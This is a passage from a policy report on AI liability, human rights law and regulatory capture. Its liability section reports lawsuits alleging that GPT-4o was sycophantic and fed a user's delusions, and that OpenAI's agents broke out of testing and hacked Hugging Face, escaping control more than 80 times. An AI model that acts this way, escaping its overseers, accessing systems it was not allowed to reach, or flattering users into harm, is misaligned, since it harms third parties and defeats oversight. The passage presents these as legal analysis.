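Most liability law in the United States is state law that judges have developed case by case. The largest group of AI cases concerns chatbots. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025).

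People who never used the chatbot have sued as well. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman who says that GPT-4o reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write fake clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on her behalf, includes claims for negligence and strict product liability, so she could still win on one if she loses on the other.

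Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In May 2025, another federal judge in Florida had let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

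State governments have also sued. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026 (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Many of the state claims allege deception under consumer protection law. These claims are easier to prove than wrongful death because the state must show that the company misled the public, not that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. They also do less for the victims, since civil penalties usually go to the state.

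Hugging Face was the main victim of the break-in, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on July 31 that it wouldn't take legal action at the time (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the break-in on September 29. The group says the incident forced it to divert work and resources, and it wants a court order against further unauthorized access. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

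California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, followed with a lawsuit on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and he calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. He wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organizations lost, pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026), and give up profits from the alleged practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found.

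Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by The Straits Times, expects negligence claims to become easier because OpenAI can argue that nobody had seen an agent break out and hack a stranger before, but the next company can't. He thinks criminal charges are unlikely to succeed because prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

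### Bills that would change the rules

Two bills in Congress take opposite approaches to liability for AI harm. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Richard Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue developers and deployers for harm that their AI systems cause. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would give some developers immunity from civil suits if they met certain conditions. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed in June that neither had advanced beyond introduction.

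Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a third approach in September. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could ask for evidence of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The reported terms don't make clear whether an injured person could sue over a breach. The draft would also block states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, and victims could be worse off if those included liability laws.

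Bills in Rhode Island and New York would help the hotel most. Weil explains that they apply when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. If neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would have to pay, however careful it had been. But Alder would then carry risks created by customers it can't watch, and it would probably charge all of its customers for those risks.

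### Causation and bankruptcy

Under strict liability, victims still have to prove who caused the harm. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack but couldn't identify the model until OpenAI came forward. A less candid developer, or an anonymous user of an open-weight model, might never have been found. Causation would be even harder to prove after a pandemic, because the victims would have to show that a chatbot gave the attacker help that a library wouldn't have.

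Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the potential harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose Alder has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster and would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. The expected harm is $2.5 billion, but Alder's expected bill is only $500 million. Alder would therefore lose money by buying a $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though society would gain from it. Birch, the hypothetical lab with no revenue, would have even less to lose.

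### Insurance, punitive damages and safe harbors

Governments could require developers to carry insurance, so that victims can collect from the insurer when the developer can't pay. Insurers can also charge careless companies more. Weil would require coverage from the time a company starts using a model internally, or earlier, since the Hugging Face attack came from a test.

A legal requirement to insure against harm from AI would amount to a ban if nobody sold the insurance, and insurers may not want to. They have little data on past losses to help them set prices, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that the new product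 law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies.

The nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and must also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, so the public bears the remaining risk. A pool would give AI companies a reason to monitor one another's safety, though a small lab might resent paying for a large company's mistakes. At a hearing described in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a German consumer federation suggested a similar compensation fund if future incidents showed a need for one.

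For disasters too large to insure, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. After a minor accident, a court would add an amount that reflected how much worse the accident could have been. Suppose an escape by Alder's agents cost a victim $2 million but carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $500 billion disaster. Alder could pay only $100 billion of that, so the court would multiply the remaining $400 billion by the chance of disaster and add $40 million in punitive damages. Charging Alder that sum whenever it took such a risk would correct its incentive without waiting for a catastrophe.

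American constitutional law is an obstacle to such awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be valid, and a $40 million award would be 20 times the $2 million in compensation. The Court has let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but in 2007 it barred them from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. The 1 in 10,000 figure would also be a guess, and each side would hire experts to argue over it. A company facing such awards would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

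Safe harbors reduce liability for developers that meet a set standard. The RISE Act would protect a developer from some claims over its AI's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product for a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model. Other proposals would protect only companies that pass an outside audit. Developers could then better predict their liability, and smaller developers that no law requires to hire an auditor would have a reason to hire one.

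The objection is that if a compliance audit passed a useless filter, the safe harbor would protect Alder from lawsuits, and the people harmed as a result would pay for the poor audit. The United States shields makers of some medical devices from many state lawsuits once the Food and Drug Administration has approved the devices. But when the Supreme Court upheld that protection in 2008, it noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application. No AI auditor yet has comparable experience or an agreed standard to apply. A more defensible safe harbor would spare audited developers punitive damages but still make them compensate the people they harm.

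## How does the law protect human rights?

Lawsuits for compensation work best when somebody can put a price on the harm. If an AI system unfairly screens a woman out of a job, she may never find out, and she would struggle to prove what the job was worth to her. Human rights law covers this kind of harm, whatever the size of the model. But governments wrote most of it to restrain themselves, not the private companies that build the most capable AI.

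### Five rights at stake

A face-recognition camera mainly threatens privacy. A general assistant can threaten several rights because people use it for almost everything.

Privacy is probably the easiest right to breach. A man could ask an agent to gather everything online about a former partner, and the agent could work out from scattered posts that she is pregnant and where she now lives. Equality is at risk when a model learns from past decisions. If a company rarely promoted women, a model trained on its decisions could rate women lower. An equality committee of PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

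Free expression depends on what people can read as well as what they can say. If most people searched and wrote through a few AI assistants, one company's decision to block questions about a protest would limit what millions could learn about it. Fair process means that people can know the case against them and answer it. A welfare office could stop a family's benefits because a model flagged them for fraud, without being able to tell them why. Dutch tax officials did much the same with a far simpler risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. They wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

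Work is also a human right. An employer could let a general system set shifts, track each worker's pace and choose whom to dismiss, which would threaten the right to fair working conditions. The right to work doesn't guarantee anyone a job, but the treaty behind it requires states to work toward full employment. A system that could do most office jobs would make that much harder. None of the AI laws described below deals with job losses.

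### Who owes what

Human rights treaties bind states, and a state can break them by failing to protect people from one another. In 1999, somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. Finnish law didn't let the police make the internet provider identify the advertiser, and in 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had failed to protect the boy's privacy. A government that left people with no remedy against an AI company could lose a case on similar grounds.

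The United States is harder to hold to these duties. It never ratified the covenant that covers work, and it ratified the one on civil and political rights with a declaration that people can't rely on it directly in American courts. The US Constitution mostly restrains government, so a chatbot company that refuses to discuss a protest doesn't violate it, and the company can claim free speech rights.

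Companies have a weaker responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles ask every company to identify how its business harms people's rights, prevent or reduce the harm, account for what it has done, and help put right any harm it caused. An AI developer that followed them would check for rights problems before and after each release, whether or not the model crossed a compute threshold. No court enforces the principles, so governments have to pass laws to make them binding, and the EU's AI Act goes furthest in doing this.

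### What the EU bans

The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. They cover harmful manipulation, social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and reading emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. The maximum fine for violating the bans is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the limit for providers of general-purpose models.

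According to the European Commission, the AI Office enforces the bans when one company supplies both the AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on. It also covers AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most other systems, and how well they enforce the bans will depend on how well member states fund them.

On December 2, 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The scandal over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, shows why existing law wasn't enough. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation in January after manipulated sexual images appeared on X. The Commission had to use the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms.

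The wording of the new ban suits general systems unusually well. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make the banned images. It also breaks the law if the images are a foreseeable outcome that users can reproduce without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable safeguards. A company that sells an all-purpose image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying that it never intended this use, but it can by showing that its filters work and that it corrects them when users find a way around them.

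Users break the law only if they set out to make the images. The ban also does not cover cartoons, or medical uses with the patient's consent.

### Impact assessments and explanations

Most of the act's rights protections apply to uses it lists as "high-risk", including hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. The businesses and agencies that use these systems, which the act calls deployers, also have duties.

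Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, how often and on whom, what harm it could do to those people, who will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national regulator. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which a deployer must abandon its plan, so an agency could accurately describe a serious danger and still go ahead.

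Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from the act's list, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that the person thinks harms their health, safety or rights. That person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The EU's data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

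A large exception lets a provider whose product falls within a listed area avoid the high-risk duties by deciding that the product poses no significant risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the product in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states refused. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a nonprofit that defends civic freedoms, says the final deal still removes two useful facts from the database: where the system is in use and why the provider thinks it qualifies for the exception. Outsiders will find it hard to challenge the provider's reasoning without seeing it.

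### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The amended Article 113 of the act delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also delayed the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year.

| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 |
| Notices on chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale) |
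| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit, including impact assessments | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The right to an explanation isn't among the postponed articles, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those doesn't apply until December 2027. A person who asked for an explanation today would probably face a dispute over whether the right applies yet.

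According to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, the Commission argues for the Omnibus on the grounds that simpler rules would cut compliance costs and leave more room to innovate. The final law's more specific reason is that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, many countries hadn't set up their regulators, and enforcing the rules anyway would have raised costs sharply.

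Rights groups respond that the EU should have finished the standards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarizes a joint analysis by nine organizations, criticizes weak evidence, too little consultation and the lack of a proper impact assessment. It warns that companies may use the period before any new law applies to try again to weaken it.

The Commission is right that a company can't easily meet a standard that nobody has written, but lawmakers could have delayed only the duties that depend on technical standards. One of the postponed duties, which now starts in December 2027, requires a deployer to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. That takes one sentence in a letter. A public agency could also have assessed the effects of its own plans before engineers agreed on accuracy tests.

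Some products will also stay exempt after the delay ends. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market by November 2027, it can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. ECNL expects providers to rush products out to qualify. The exemption is hard to apply to general assistants, because developers update them every few weeks and somebody would have to decide which update was significant.

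The groups and the Commission also disagree about using sensitive data to check for bias. To find out whether a tool rejects disabled applicants more often, a company has to know which applicants are disabled, but European law tightly restricts the use of health data. The Omnibus lets providers and deployers of any AI system use such data to look for bias if less sensitive data would not be enough. They must protect it, share it with nobody and delete it afterward. AlgorithmWatch worries that this will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The worry is reasonable, but without the data some discrimination would be nearly impossible to prove. The Omnibus is weaker in another respect, because it requires these checks only for high-risk systems.

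ECNL saw a bigger threat in a companion proposal on data protection, which was still under negotiation in May. It would narrow the definition of personal data and let AI companies use data they had collected for other reasons to train models without asking for consent. Since the AI Act borrows some definitions from data protection law, a company that could claim its data wasn't personal might also escape parts of the act.

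### Labels, and rights risks in the largest models

Since August 2, a company that offers a chatbot in the EU has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake must disclose it. According to WSGR Data Advisor, businesses must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by physical traits. More than 180 organizations have signed a voluntary code on how to mark and label content.

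Labels protect people from deception, but they do little for the person shown in a fake nude, which is a good reason to have the ban as well. A label also wouldn't help a job applicant whose CV goes into a model that she never talks to.

Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address threats to fundamental rights, but the separate Code of Practice for these models gives rights less weight than other risks. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but a company could conclude that hiring bias, for example, isn't systemic. The AI Office could disagree, but it would need good evidence about how employers use the model.

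### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. In September 2024, it opened the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, for signature (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries that join must make sure AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations. People must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially shaped. Countries must also assess risks to rights throughout a system's life, and consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses.

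The Council of Europe's AI convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. As a compromise, each country chooses whether to apply the same principles to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU promised to apply the principles through its AI Act, but the Omnibus has postponed some of the rules that would do this.

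Countries don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though these activities must still respect international law. The convention doesn't cover national defense at all. It also doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. For example, if AGI agents escaped from a test and copied strangers' private messages, the developer's government would have to treat the test as covered.

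Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect, including for most private-sector activity. The treaty has almost no effect yet because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. In late October the Dutch database showed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified, on May 15, 2026. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three members. Even if they all ratified this month, the treaty couldn't take effect before April 2027.

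Governments have reasons to delay ratifying the convention. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports lawyer Mujib Jimoh's argument that signing already gives a government a reputation for supporting human rights, while ratifying requires parliamentary work and perhaps new laws. A signature still has some legal force, because a signatory must not defeat the convention's purpose. Once in force, the convention would create a conference of its members to discuss how countries apply it. The conference couldn't punish anyone or hear a case from a person whose rights a company had violated.

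### Colorado's retreat

Colorado tried to go further than the convention. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. The new law starts on January 1, 2027. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), it covers only technology used in "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the change, notes that the new law also drops the requirement for a risk management program.

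Colorado's new AI act mostly gives people notice and a chance to have decisions reviewed. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that after an adverse decision, people can correct wrong personal data and ask for meaningful human review. Developers and users of AI can both be liable under the state's older discrimination laws. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the new act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The old act would have required companies to look for bias before anyone complained, while the new one relies on people to notice that they were treated badly and ask for a correction or review.

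Enforcement may not begin on time. xAI has challenged Colorado's law in court, and LawFuel, a legal news site, reported after the signing that a stay on enforcement also covered the replacement law. The stay was to last until 14 days after the court ruled on a request that xAI would file only once the state had finished writing its rules. If the stay is still in place on January 1, companies will have duties that nobody can enforce.

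### Two thousand job applicants

Suppose a private logistics company in Germany receives 2,000 job applications, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. A manager gives them all to the general assistant made by Alder, the hypothetical large developer, and asks for the best 100. The assistant picks 75 men and 25 women, partly because it marked down anyone with a career gap, and more of the women than the men had taken time off to raise children. The manager reads those 100 applications and rejects the other 1,900 without reading them.

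The men had a 6.3 percent chance of reaching the list and the women 3.1 percent. If sex made no difference, the list would have had about 40 women instead of 25, and a number that low would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. Since 1978, American agencies have used a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate suggests discrimination, and the women's rate was about half the men's.

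European equality law already prohibits employers from using a rule that looks neutral but puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless they can justify it. Once a woman presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. Those facts are hard to get because only the employer has the numbers. In 2012 the EU's top court considered the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview. It ruled that she had no right to see the company's information, but that a court could hold a complete refusal to share any of it against the company.

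Data protection law may help her more. The same court ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The manager never looked at the 1,900 rejected applications, so a court might well treat those rejections as automated too. The women could then ask for human review and for the logic behind the ranking. The AI Act doesn't help yet, because it doesn't require a label for an assistant that doesn't talk to the applicants, and its high-risk duties for hiring won't apply for almost a year.

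From December 2027, under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. Because the manager turned Alder's general assistant into a hiring tool, the logistics company would have to document the design and test the accuracy of a system that it didn't build and can't inspect. Under the Omnibus, Alder must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers mustn't turn its assistant into a high-risk system. Alder could easily add that restriction to its terms of use. Even then, it would still owe business customers the basic documentation that the act requires for its model.

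The rejected women would gain a right to know that the company had used AI, and a right to an explanation. But the explanation might be poor, since the fluent reason a language model gives for a ranking can have little to do with what caused it. The manager can honestly report that the assistant preferred "stronger candidates". The company doesn't have to carry out an impact assessment because it is private and provides no public service, though a city hospital doing the same thing would.

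In Colorado, from January 2027, the women could ask for a person to reconsider their applications, if the state counts a general assistant as covered technology when an employer uses it this way. The right to correct data wouldn't help, because the career gaps were real. They could also sue under discrimination law. In a California case, Derek Mobley claims that screening software from the company Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. In 2024 a federal judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. That theory would be weaker against Alder, which never offered to do hiring for employers. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois don't cover the women's case.

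### Do rules based on purpose fit AGI?

The outcome in this example depends on who gave the assistant its purpose. The EU's high-risk rules suit a product designed for hiring, tested on applicants and sold to personnel departments. AGI would have no such specific purpose. Customers would buy it because they could ask it for anything, and a single agent might do the accounts, rank job applicants and recommend dismissals in the same week.

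With an agent, it may be unclear whether anybody chose the high-risk use. If the manager had said only "fill the vacancy", the agent could have decided on its own to rank people and chosen which facts about them to look up. The company would still have used AI for hiring, but an impact assessment is meant to describe the planned use, and nobody would have planned for the agent to rank people.

The Omnibus's ban on sexual images suggests a better approach, because it covers what a system foreseeably does when its maker lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for high-risk uses. If a developer knew from its own records that thousands of employers were using its assistant to rank applicants, it would have to test the assistant for bias or stop it from ranking them, whatever its terms of use allowed. The rule would need limits so that developers don't have to read every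 customer's conversations to find such uses. Equality law and data protection law apply to the decision regardless of the tool, so they don't need such a rule. The Council of Europe's convention is also broad enough to cover these uses, but it is too general to settle a case.

Another difficulty is that discrimination law handles individual employers well but was not designed for a single system that half the economy uses. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it makes the same mistake about her each time, the chance is one in five. Each employer's error rate is still 20 percent, so a regulator that examined employers one by one would miss the problem.

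### Joining rights rules to catastrophe rules

The best argument for including rights in frontier AI laws is that a developer can test a widely used model for bias once, while thousands of employers would each have to look for it without being able to see inside the model. The EU's rules for the most advanced models already go some way toward covering rights. The American frontier bills, as CSIS notes, cover only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and, in most cases, loss of control. Some accidents are both safety failures and rights violations. An agent that breaks into a hospital's systems and copies its records has violated patients' privacy, even if the harm is far below a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

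There are good reasons to keep rights protections separate from laws on catastrophic risk. A small model can discriminate against women in hiring as efficiently as a large one, so a law limited to frontier models would leave out most of the tools employers use. The two also require different expertise, since an expert on pathogens has no particular insight into hiring. Officials can count toward a catastrophe threshold, but nobody could say how many unfair rejections should take a model off the market. And if "threats to rights" could trigger an emergency order, an official who disliked a chatbot's political answers could justify one by claiming to protect the public from manipulation.

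American politics also favors regulating discrimination separately from frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he criticized Colorado's original act, arguing that it could push models toward false answers. A frontier AI bill that also covered discrimination would probably lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

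Portfolio reports that some experts think talk of extinction hides existing problems, such as biased algorithms and opaque decisions. When European and other leaders called for global controls on advanced AI, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs AlgorithmWatch, argued that negotiations would take years, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said governments could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. He has a point about speed, but the gaps in incident reporting and the postponed hiring rules show that existing law doesn't cover everything.

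The most sensible approach would be to share the information and keep the powers separate. California could require large frontier developers to add the results of discrimination and privacy tests to the release reports they already publish. Test results are closer to facts than to opinions, so this requirement should be easier to defend in court than one for the company's views on fairness. Agencies that enforce employment law could then use the results against employers, without any power over the model. The reports would not cover Cedar, the hypothetical efficient lab below the compute threshold, but discrimination law would still apply to every employer that used its model.

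## Who holds regulators and governments to account?

Every rule described so far relies on officials to use their powers for the public's benefit. Companies may shape those rules to suit themselves, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Officials may also turn their power over AI against critics, rivals or the public. Limiting officials' powers to prevent such abuse can make capture easier, because a weaker regulator may be less able to resist companies.

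### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes its terms. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk above the usual threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the block, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

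The draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Evaluators would need no license. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

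Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some of what the company wants. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

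Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a more sympathetic explanation from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. The draft is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about that after the government cut off its models in June. But the same clauses would protect a reckless developer from an honest regulator. By the end of November Bullock was harsher, and Common Dreams quotes him saying that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it contained none of the sensible measures in Amodei's latest essay.

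### Can a company sincerely ask for limits on itself?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called the November plan in that essay "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The economist George Stigler made the classic version of this argument in 1971, writing that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. If evaluators, audits and risk assessments cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 percent of revenue for a company earning $68 billion, but 3.3 percent for Cedar, the hypothetical efficient lab with $600 million.

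A company can gain from a rule and still believe in it. Thomas Schelling, another economist, noted that hockey players who choose not to wear helmets may still vote for a rule that makes everyone wear one. Each player wants the protection but doesn't want to be the only one to give up the advantage of playing without a helmet. An AI company could sincerely want all companies to slow down for the same reason.

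Motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Better tests are whether the rule binds its author as tightly as the author's rivals and whether anyone else can strengthen it later. The leaked draft does badly on the second test because neither the states nor the Commerce Department could strengthen it. Amodei's November plan does better because he says states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections. Nobody has yet put that plan into a bill that Anthropic could publicly support or oppose.

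Capture can also produce weak rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens regulation instead of using it against competitors. Most of the publicly documented industry influence on AI law has worked this way, including on SB 53's higher revenue threshold and the shortened White House review period. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fear another version. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, they argue that scientists can't reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with the government's endorsement.

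### Money in the midterms

Two rival groups funded largely by technology money spent more than $117 million on the 2026 midterms. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, which Anthropic and Amodei helped fund, spent over $63 million on candidates who favor stricter rules. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, spent at least $54 million in favor of lighter federal regulation. At least 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats, so their wins are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

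In a New York Democratic primary in June, Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, the architect of the state's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost even though Public First spent more. The money may have more effect on politicians who aren't targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, argues that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into leaving the industry alone. Such intimidation would be hard to detect, because lawmakers would respond by not introducing bills.

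There is better evidence that donations help donors get meetings with officials. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group said the attendees were donors, senior officials were at least three times as likely to meet them.

### What makes capture more likely

Regulatory capture is more likely when a few companies have a lot at stake and everyone else has only a little. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that small groups organize more easily because each member gains enough to make the effort worthwhile. The handful of frontier AI developers fit this description, while the millions of people who might suffer from a bad rule mostly don't know it exists.

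Regulators' dependence on the industry for information also matters. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering which problems governments discuss, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts' main worry was that this influence would leave regulation missing, weak or lopsided. The interviews collected opinions and did not measure influence, but the answers are consistent with the imbalance in knowledge between developers and everyone else.

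In a 2010 study of corporate takeover rules, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, but loses much of that advantage when an issue becomes prominent. AI is now prominent, so a company would find it hard to defeat a popular bill in public. Companies will probably have the most influence over details that attract far less attention, such as the definition of a "substantial modification" or the scoring method for a bioweapons test.

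The evidence on officials who move to industry is more mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found in 2015 that those who later joined firms defending companies had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps to show off their skill. Banning such moves might therefore do little good, and would make it harder for an AI regulator to recruit people who understand the models. Paying for independent expertise looks more promising. Many American states fund an official advocate who argues for households when a utility asks to raise its prices, and an AI regulator could hear from a similar advocate before approving a standard.

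### Exemptions for national security

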